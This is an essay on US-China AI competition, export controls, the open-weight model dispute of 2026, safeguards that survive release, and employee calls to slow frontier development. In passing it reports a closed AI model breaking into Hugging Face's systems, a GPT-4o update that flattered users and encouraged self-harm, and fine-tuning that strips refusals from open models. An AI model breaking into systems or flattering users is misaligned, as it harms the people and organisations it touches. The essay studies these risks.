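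Anthropic also expects AI to decide military contests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The May paper gives a more concrete example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and link them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

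A separate racing argument is that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less. Governments will also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei had already met this fear in debates over American AI bills, whose opponents warned that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. In February 2025, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that their argument was "absolutely correct". He proposed making the American lead big enough that the United States could slow down without losing it.

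### A lead as a supply of time

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, a pause would put the United States behind a rival whose own AI might be unsafe.

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amodei had published in January 2025, argued from national power and did not make this safety argument. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help to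 build better AI. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models.

By May 2026 Anthropic had added the safety argument, moved its date for transformative AI to 2028 and made distillation one of its main complaints. It had also specified that it wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the paper's favourable scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. They spread quickly through China's economy and security services, and through much of the rest of the world because they are cheap. When it published the paper, Anthropic estimated that the actual American lead was "at least several months".

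The company also says that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, since the lead gives it more influence. The theory supports this only in part. A leader needs something to offer, but Stafford and Trager's bargain can fail if the gap is too large. Recent evidence is also inconclusive. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The following month, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American research lead at only a few months. Some cooperation is therefore possible without a large lead, though a hotline requires much less of either country than a limit on development would.

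### The race to the top

A lead over China would not by itself make American companies careful. For that, Amodei relies on a race to the top, in which competition pushes rivals towards better safety practices. One company shows that a careful practice is workable, and pressure from recruits, customers and the press leads others to adopt it. Other companies can also copy the safety techniques it publishes, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei stresses that a race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

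Amodei's most specific example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the practice only "X", which makes the account hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise X to fit in at Anthropic and so give other companies an exaggerated idea of X's importance. Even CA23 (2026), a severe critic of the company, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

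Amodei says a leading company has more power to push others to improve, but he admits that by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less strongly. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but we can't tell from that record how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

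The race to the top may also not extend to developers abroad. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies share a legal system, so when one behaves much better than the rest, the others have to worry about regulators coming after them. OpenAI and DeepSeek share no government that could put that pressure on both. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and some imitation may be happening. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although these decisions may have had nothing to do with Anthropic.

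### Chips and copying

A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for care, as Amodei acknowledged to ChinaTalk. Limiting the rival's chips widens the gap without reducing that time, so someone worried about racing might favour export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

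Large chip purchases are also hard to hide. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but would struggle to hide one worth $10 billion or $100 billion. He thought export controls were meant to keep China from getting millions of chips, so he didn't see DeepSeek's tens of thousands as proof that the controls had failed.

Anthropic wants the US government to close several gaps in the controls. It asks for more money to catch smugglers and for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including its maintenance. It also wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, which is still possible because the controls cover chip sales but not remote access. Amodei supports three bills in Congress, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In his June essay, Amodei makes such controls part of a wider plan in which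 democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking tools freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they accepted the coalition's standards.

Anthropic proposes countering distillation with penalties, a law stating clearly that it is illegal to harvest a model's outputs through fraudulent accounts, and more information sharing among American labs. It argues that chip controls would also help, since a lab needs computing power to learn from the outputs it collects. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies are based. It also proposes that the government promote exports of American AI, so that fewer countries come to depend on Chinese models and data centres.

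These policies sort developers by country, not by how careful they are. Mistral would presumably be in the coalition and could buy as many chips as it could afford. xAI benefits from the controls as much as Anthropic does, while Z.ai remains subject to them no matter how long it spends hardening a model. Whether a developer releases its weights also makes little difference. Amodei told ChinaTalk that competition depends mainly on how strong a model is, and that whether its weights are available is mostly "a red herring". The policy case therefore depends heavily on the claim about authoritarian government. A concern about carelessness alone would support rules for careless developers everywhere, including in the United States.

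Critics also doubt that the controls will work for long. They worry that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China began its major chip programmes years before the controls and still lags far behind. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought that was too late to matter because the critical period would end by 2030. Critics also worry that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Anthropic answers that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also require chips.

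### Dogma and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, criticizes the May paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He uses "dogma" to mean confident opinion without a basis in fact. He accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence and offering readers a false choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He argues that national ecosystems are more entangled than that, citing Perplexity, an American AI company that offers subscribers a Kimi model from Moonshot.

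His objection to the timetable matters for export controls. Amodei's January 2025 essay put the arrival of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the May paper put it in 2028. Ding jokes that it is always two years away. If its effects on national power are a decade or more off, China has time to build its own chips, and the controls may do more harm than good. This part of the critique has held up less well than the rest. By September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

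Ding's stronger point is that capabilities turn into power slowly. He has studied more than ten technologies with broad uses, and each took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China has often been slow to spread new technologies, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. A Chinese lab could therefore match the best American model without China gaining an equal military or economic advantage. Ding expects the same delay even if AI speeds up its own development. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product, but the small team of engineers still had to spend every Friday, for a time, cleaning up that code.

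A commenter on Ding's article replied that he is too dismissive of self-improving AI. The comparison with electricity also fits hacking poorly, because software can take effect as soon as someone runs it. Firefox's developers fixed a record number of bugs in only a month with Mythos Preview. Ding accepts that the Chinese government might get early access to a similar Chinese model, though he is not convinced that such models help attackers more than defenders. His argument seems sound for factories and most weapons, but much weaker for cyberattacks.

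In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what counts as a lead. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles, and each might lead for a month at a time. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Anthropic partly accepts this. Its May paper treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate fronts of the competition, and warns that China could win on those fronts with slightly worse models. A lead measured in months of model progress is therefore a less reliable source of security than the 12-to-24-month target suggests.

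Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues, but the passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race, not the distance between them. The model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe supports his doubt better, because it includes a capable, hostile rival that is behind and might gamble while the lead is narrow. Anthropic's plan has to go through a narrow lead to reach a wide one.

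### How the plan looks from China

A hostile race is more likely if each side sees the other's precautions as a threat. In what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself look aggressive to another, whose response leaves both less safe. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

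Amodei's September essay drew the kind of reaction this theory predicts. The essay called for slower development and also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

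Official statements and state media are weak evidence of what people in China believe, since they are partly meant to influence foreign governments. A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is better evidence. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu dreads what AI will do to his profession but sees no point in holding back, because other companies would build the same models anyway. He stays at DeepSeek partly because he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning closely resembles Amodei's argument that someone will build advanced AI, so it had better be his own company. Zhang found that readers in China's online technology communities overwhelmingly supported Liu.

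In defense of the lead, Amodei says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical or economic benefits of AI. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. China has little reason to rely on these assurances, however, because a lead large enough to deter it could also be used to coerce it. A better defense is that China's ambitions came before American pressure, as its early spending on chips suggests, so American restraint might not change them.

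After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government recently discouraged its labs from buying it, so that they would use Chinese chips instead. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, sees this as the clearest sign that China is not sprinting towards human-level AI at any cost. If so, the United States has more room to slow down and less need for a large lead. But China may also have made this choice because it expects a long contest and does not want to depend on its rival for chips.

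### How much safety a lead can buy

In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make AI follow their intentions more reliably. The entire lead that Anthropic hopes to secure is also a year or two. By Bauschard's account, Amodei also holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, which is currently a matter of months.

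Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would fall far short. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers would need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He and Amodei disagree here mainly about how hard the technical problem is, which export policy cannot settle.

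Parrack is more hopeful because he sees the main American advantage as computing power, which allows faster research, rather than a fixed lead of some months. He estimates that a leading American lab might work 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese lab. The American lab could then run at about 53% of full speed without losing ground and put the rest of its computing power into safety and security. If China can steal model weights or copy research secrets, the calculation fails and Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory."

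Copying could also work in favour of a slowdown. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter article, suggests that if Chinese labs advance mainly by learning from American models, they would slow down when American labs did. The article describes this as speculation, but the idea exposes a tension in Anthropic's position, because the more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the less likely they are to overtake an American industry that pauses.

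Even a long national lead may not give any one company much time. In CA23's view, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research, but will probably have less than a month to do so. That time is limited by its lead over its nearest competitors, which are American. Chip controls on China cannot give Anthropic more time, but a law that slowed every American developer could. This is one reason Amodei now wants common limits on the pace of development.

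Whoever holds the lead may also choose not to give up any of it for safety. In the May paper's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and nobody pauses. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not. A government also has a reason to keep its lead if it wants the military and economic power that comes with it. Export controls might give American developers an extra year, but they do not require anyone to use it for testing.

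## The case for open-weight competition, and what releasing weights changes

If the plan to stay ahead succeeds, a handful of American companies will control the most capable AI. Defenders of open-weight models think this would be dangerous even if those companies were careful. They want many developers to publish capable models, so that nobody has to depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The best-known statement of their case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that the chipmaker Nvidia published on 24 July 2026 with 24 other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

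### What the defenders say

Much of the letter is about cost and control. Startups, universities and public agencies can build on a published model without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can cut them off. The signatories add that competition "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

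The worry about being cut off has some basis. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, as Forlini (2026) recalls in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. A business running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working. Mistral sells to customers who fear being cut off.

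DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers did not sign a letter about American leadership, but some of them make similar arguments. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, makes one version of the case. It adds that people can adapt open models to languages that commercial developers neglect, and that open weights give more countries a say in how AI develops. DeepSeek's position may be more radical. Mowshowitz, a hostile source, describes its rhetoric in *AI #179 Part 2* as favouring the open release even of AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Distrust of American companies also plays a part, as it does in Liu Shengyu's reasons for staying at DeepSeek.

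The letter's boldest claim is that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and each becomes a single point of failure if everyone relies on a few of them. When weights are public, thousands of people can look for faults and develop safeguards. The signatories compare this to open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code.

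Outside scrutiny is one benefit of releasing weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Some of that work, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, requires the weights.

The comparison with software is weaker, and Mowshowitz thinks it mostly fails. A programmer can read source code, fix a faulty line and send everyone the correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. A researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour in a model often has no clean way to remove it. Mowshowitz also mentions a proposal to give researchers full access to a model's internals without publishing its weights. That would preserve much of the scrutiny, although the developer would choose who gets access.

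The signatories also treat additional competitors simply as a benefit. They don't address the fact that in most of the race models, more competitors make a catastrophe more likely. A defender could reply that those models measure only the chance of catastrophe, and so leave out what a company or government might do to everyone else with AI that works as intended.

### The dispute of July 2026

American officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese models for at least a year before the letter. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2025. Listing them would in effect have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed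 security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who didn't want regulation to slow innovation blocked both ideas. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off again in June 2026 to avoid friction with Beijing, after an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms.

Kimi K3 revived the debate a month later. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting on talks between the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The options they discussed included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

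The letter was a response to these reports. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not sign.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives to the army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will misbehave. He thinks open weights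 may add to this danger, but that a ban would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) is also sceptical of a ban. It notes that the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems ran on American chips in an American data centre for an American company, and predicts that a ban would mostly hurt American startups that depend on cheap Chinese models.

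Washington backed away from a ban, at least for a time. The testing framework that the White House completed in August covers closed models that companies submit voluntarily. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. It therefore leaves out many of the models that Amodei wanted the government to test. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

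Mandatory testing would restrict open-weight developers more than closed ones, even under identical rules. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add filters and pass. An open-weight developer has far fewer remedies, and Tse and colleagues accept that open-weight models must trigger concern at a lower capability level. Some open-weight developers could therefore see a uniform test as a ban on their best models. Amodei responds that testing should establish whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, before anyone decides.

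### Who gains from the warnings

Five days before the letter appeared, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies had come forward every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security.

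Amodei opposes a ban and says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. But whatever his reasons, the chip controls and distillation measures he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. OpenAI's position is less clear, since it signed a letter against restricting open models in the same month that it was reportedly seeking restrictions on some of them.

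The letter's supporters also have money at stake. Forlini points out that widely available models create more buyers for Nvidia's chips, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on Nvidia less. Replit, another signatory, sells services built on other companies' models and would welcome lower prices. Mowshowitz quotes critics who ask when Nvidia and Microsoft will open up their own software.

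Companies on both sides have strong commercial interests, so accusing the closed labs of self-interest does little to resolve the debate. Those interests give outsiders good reason to discount claims that only an interested company can check, such as Anthropic's accounts of distillation or Nvidia's assurances about defenders, but they don't affect whether a released model can help someone make a pathogen.

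### What a developer gives up

The letter's signatories concede that weights are beyond the developer's control after release. The first safeguard lost is usually the model's refusal of unsafe requests. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general ability. Across open-weight text models generally, Casper and colleagues count thousands that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards.

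Refusals can also disappear by accident. When a business retrains a model on its own harmless documents, the model may become more willing to answer dangerous requests, and the business may never notice.

Released weights do not include the developer's filters or account monitoring. A hosting company can add its own protections, but the developer can't make it do so. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. If a criminal group uses a closed model to write ransomware, the developer may spot the pattern, ban the accounts and tighten its filters. If the group uses an open-weight model, the developer may first learn of the misuse from news reports.

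Developers also cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can publish a corrected model, but only people who choose to install it get the correction.

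Tse and colleagues' list of risks omits loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. They see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports their view, because a closed model did it. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had permanently deactivated that model. Nobody could have done that if its weights had been public, so open release probably does matter once a model has misbehaved.

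The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection against misuse for now, because running and retraining them takes a lot of hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect most misuse of frontier open-weight models to come from well-resourced attackers. This protection will weaken if hardware gets cheaper or smaller models reach the same ability.

### Marginal risk

These losses matter only to the extent that the model enables harm that people could not easily do already. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds, which can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

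Suppose amateurs make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital computers. Ten would succeed without AI, and 50 would succeed with the best model that anyone can already download. Releasing a new model that would also produce 50 successes would add no break-ins, even though the model is dangerous, because attackers already have one as good. If the new model would produce 120 successes, releasing it would add 70 break-ins a year.

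That figure depends on several choices:

- If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months anyway, the release only brings the harm forward. It adds about 18 break-ins, not 70.
- Suppose a closed model could produce 150 successes without safeguards, but its safeguards hold attackers to 60. Measured against what attackers can actually get, the release adds 60 break-ins. Measured against the unprotected model, it seems to add none.
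- Five developers might each release a model that adds 14 break-ins to the last one. Each can say that its own contribution is small, yet together they have added 70.

OpenAI had to make such choices with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing, and compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In an outside evaluation, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might add a small amount of biological capability, and OpenAI released the model.

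They did not retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do, which made the added risk look larger. For the closed comparison, they used a version of OpenAI's o3 model without its refusals to represent the most an attacker might get out of a closed model. This made the added risk look smaller, because real attackers may get much less.

The calculation changes as open models approach the frontier. A developer well behind it can nearly always point to an equally good model that people can already download, but the developer of the best open-weight model has to compare it with closed models that carry safeguards. A shorter gap also means that software companies with access to closed models have less time to repair flaws before an open model exposes them. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less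 than a year ahead of open-weight ones. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was scoring above GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, though Moonshot had deliberately weakened its model's hacking ability. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence that the best open-weight models of late 2026 are safe to release.

### Safeguards that can survive release

Since users can retrain a model to stop refusing, researchers have tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. An automatic filter flagged documents containing terms associated with biological threats, and in one version a second program reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. The whole filter took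 less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on everything else. The researchers then retrained them on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid one of those methods, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

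A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences withstood this combined with hostile retraining. Ten thousand steps of retraining is also not many for an attacker who already has the equipment. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be getting good training material, since the harmless substitute they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also tiny by current standards, as Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters.

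OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It cut several sources of biology training text roughly in half, then compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without the cut. The two models differed little in their knowledge of biology. Half the text may simply be enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and note that developers rarely publish those details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls filtering a state-of-the-art method, but adds that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a modified model's worst possible behaviour.

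Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because it removes knowledge that hospitals and drug companies may pay for. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, tested a way around this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, the model learned from text on each of these subjects, such as virology, mainly through that subject's module. The researchers could then remove the model's knowledge of a subject by deleting its module.

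The test model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was hard to restore through hostile retraining. One training run produced five versions of the model, while filtering needed five runs. When half the training data had no subject labels, which is more realistic, deleting modules worked better than filtering.

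In principle, a developer could sell the full model to vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. Amodei mentioned this research in his reply as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The research is still preliminary. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, Anthropic had not used the method in any product, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Removal worked better in larger models relative to their overall ability, but they still knew more about the deleted subjects than smaller models.

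### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Amodei answered that it seemed "at least as likely" to him that broad access would help attackers more. Their disagreement is easier to judge separately for software and biology, because defenders can respond much faster in software.

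Once a software flaw is found, fixing it often takes little further work, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. Open weights also let a security team study malicious code on its own machines without asking a model developer's permission, as Hugging Face's staff did after the break-in. Nvidia says the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" (quoted in Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). It has also launched an alliance for open security tools, which grew to more than 230 members.

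In the best example of AI helping defenders, Firefox fixed a record number of bugs in a month using Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that attackers could not get at the time. Publishing the weights would have given both sides the model on the same day. Large companies might still have had an advantage over attackers, since they can check their own code before they ship it. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians probably wouldn't have, because it has to wait for suppliers to issue fixes and then find time to install them. In the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz expected that open models would probably match Mythos within a year. In his view, the outcome will depend on how many flaws people fix before then.

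A sensible compromise for software is to give defenders access first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. Moonshot usually sells access to a model for a week or two before publishing its weights, but many suppliers would need longer than that to repair serious flaws.

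Defence is much harder in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A better model may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of patients. The letter uses cybersecurity as its example of defence and does not mention biology.

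How close any model is to enabling such an attack is much less certain. Most of OpenAI's tests measure knowledge or planning, not success in a laboratory, and even the retrained gpt-oss fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Models have improved a great deal since those tests in 2025. But defence is slower in biology than in software regardless of how models score, so the claim that openness favours defenders is much weaker for biology.

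Filtering also seems to suit biology better than hacking. A developer can remove specialised knowledge about dangerous viruses without harming most of what customers want from a model. Hacking is harder to separate because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A developer that wants to publish a capable model could therefore filter out the most dangerous biology and give defenders early access to the model's hacking skills. Both precautions take time or reduce revenue, and a rival that skips them can release sooner.

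## The case for slowing down together

A common limit on speed is attractive because if every developer has to spend two extra months on safety, none loses customers to a rival that skipped the work. Until recently, the people campaigning for a slowdown were mostly academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies moved closer to their position by signing the statement "Pacing the Frontier".

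### The employees' statement

In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs warn that the leading companies think they may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say society might need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow all frontier AI development. They therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for doing so. Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

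The AI workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. A week later the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement by a US congressman who backed the request. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz found only xAI conspicuously missing. The signatories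 made up roughly 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, but a much larger share of the best-known researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

The signatories expect very different things. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, because nobody will stop alone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, a number he calls very approximate. Ball later said that he and most signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz quotes this comment and Thomas's estimate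 in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

The statement's wording leaves room for all of them, which its critics dislike. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complains that a phrase like "emerging risks" lets the public think of security breaches while the signatories mean AI that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate but thinks it was necessary to get so many signatures. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence about when they would use it.

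### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei went further and argued that companies should already be slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compared studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

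He also thinks there is less time left, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. The break-in at Hugging Face changed his mind too, as it did for many others in the industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

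1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, from an organisation such as the evaluation group METR, roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
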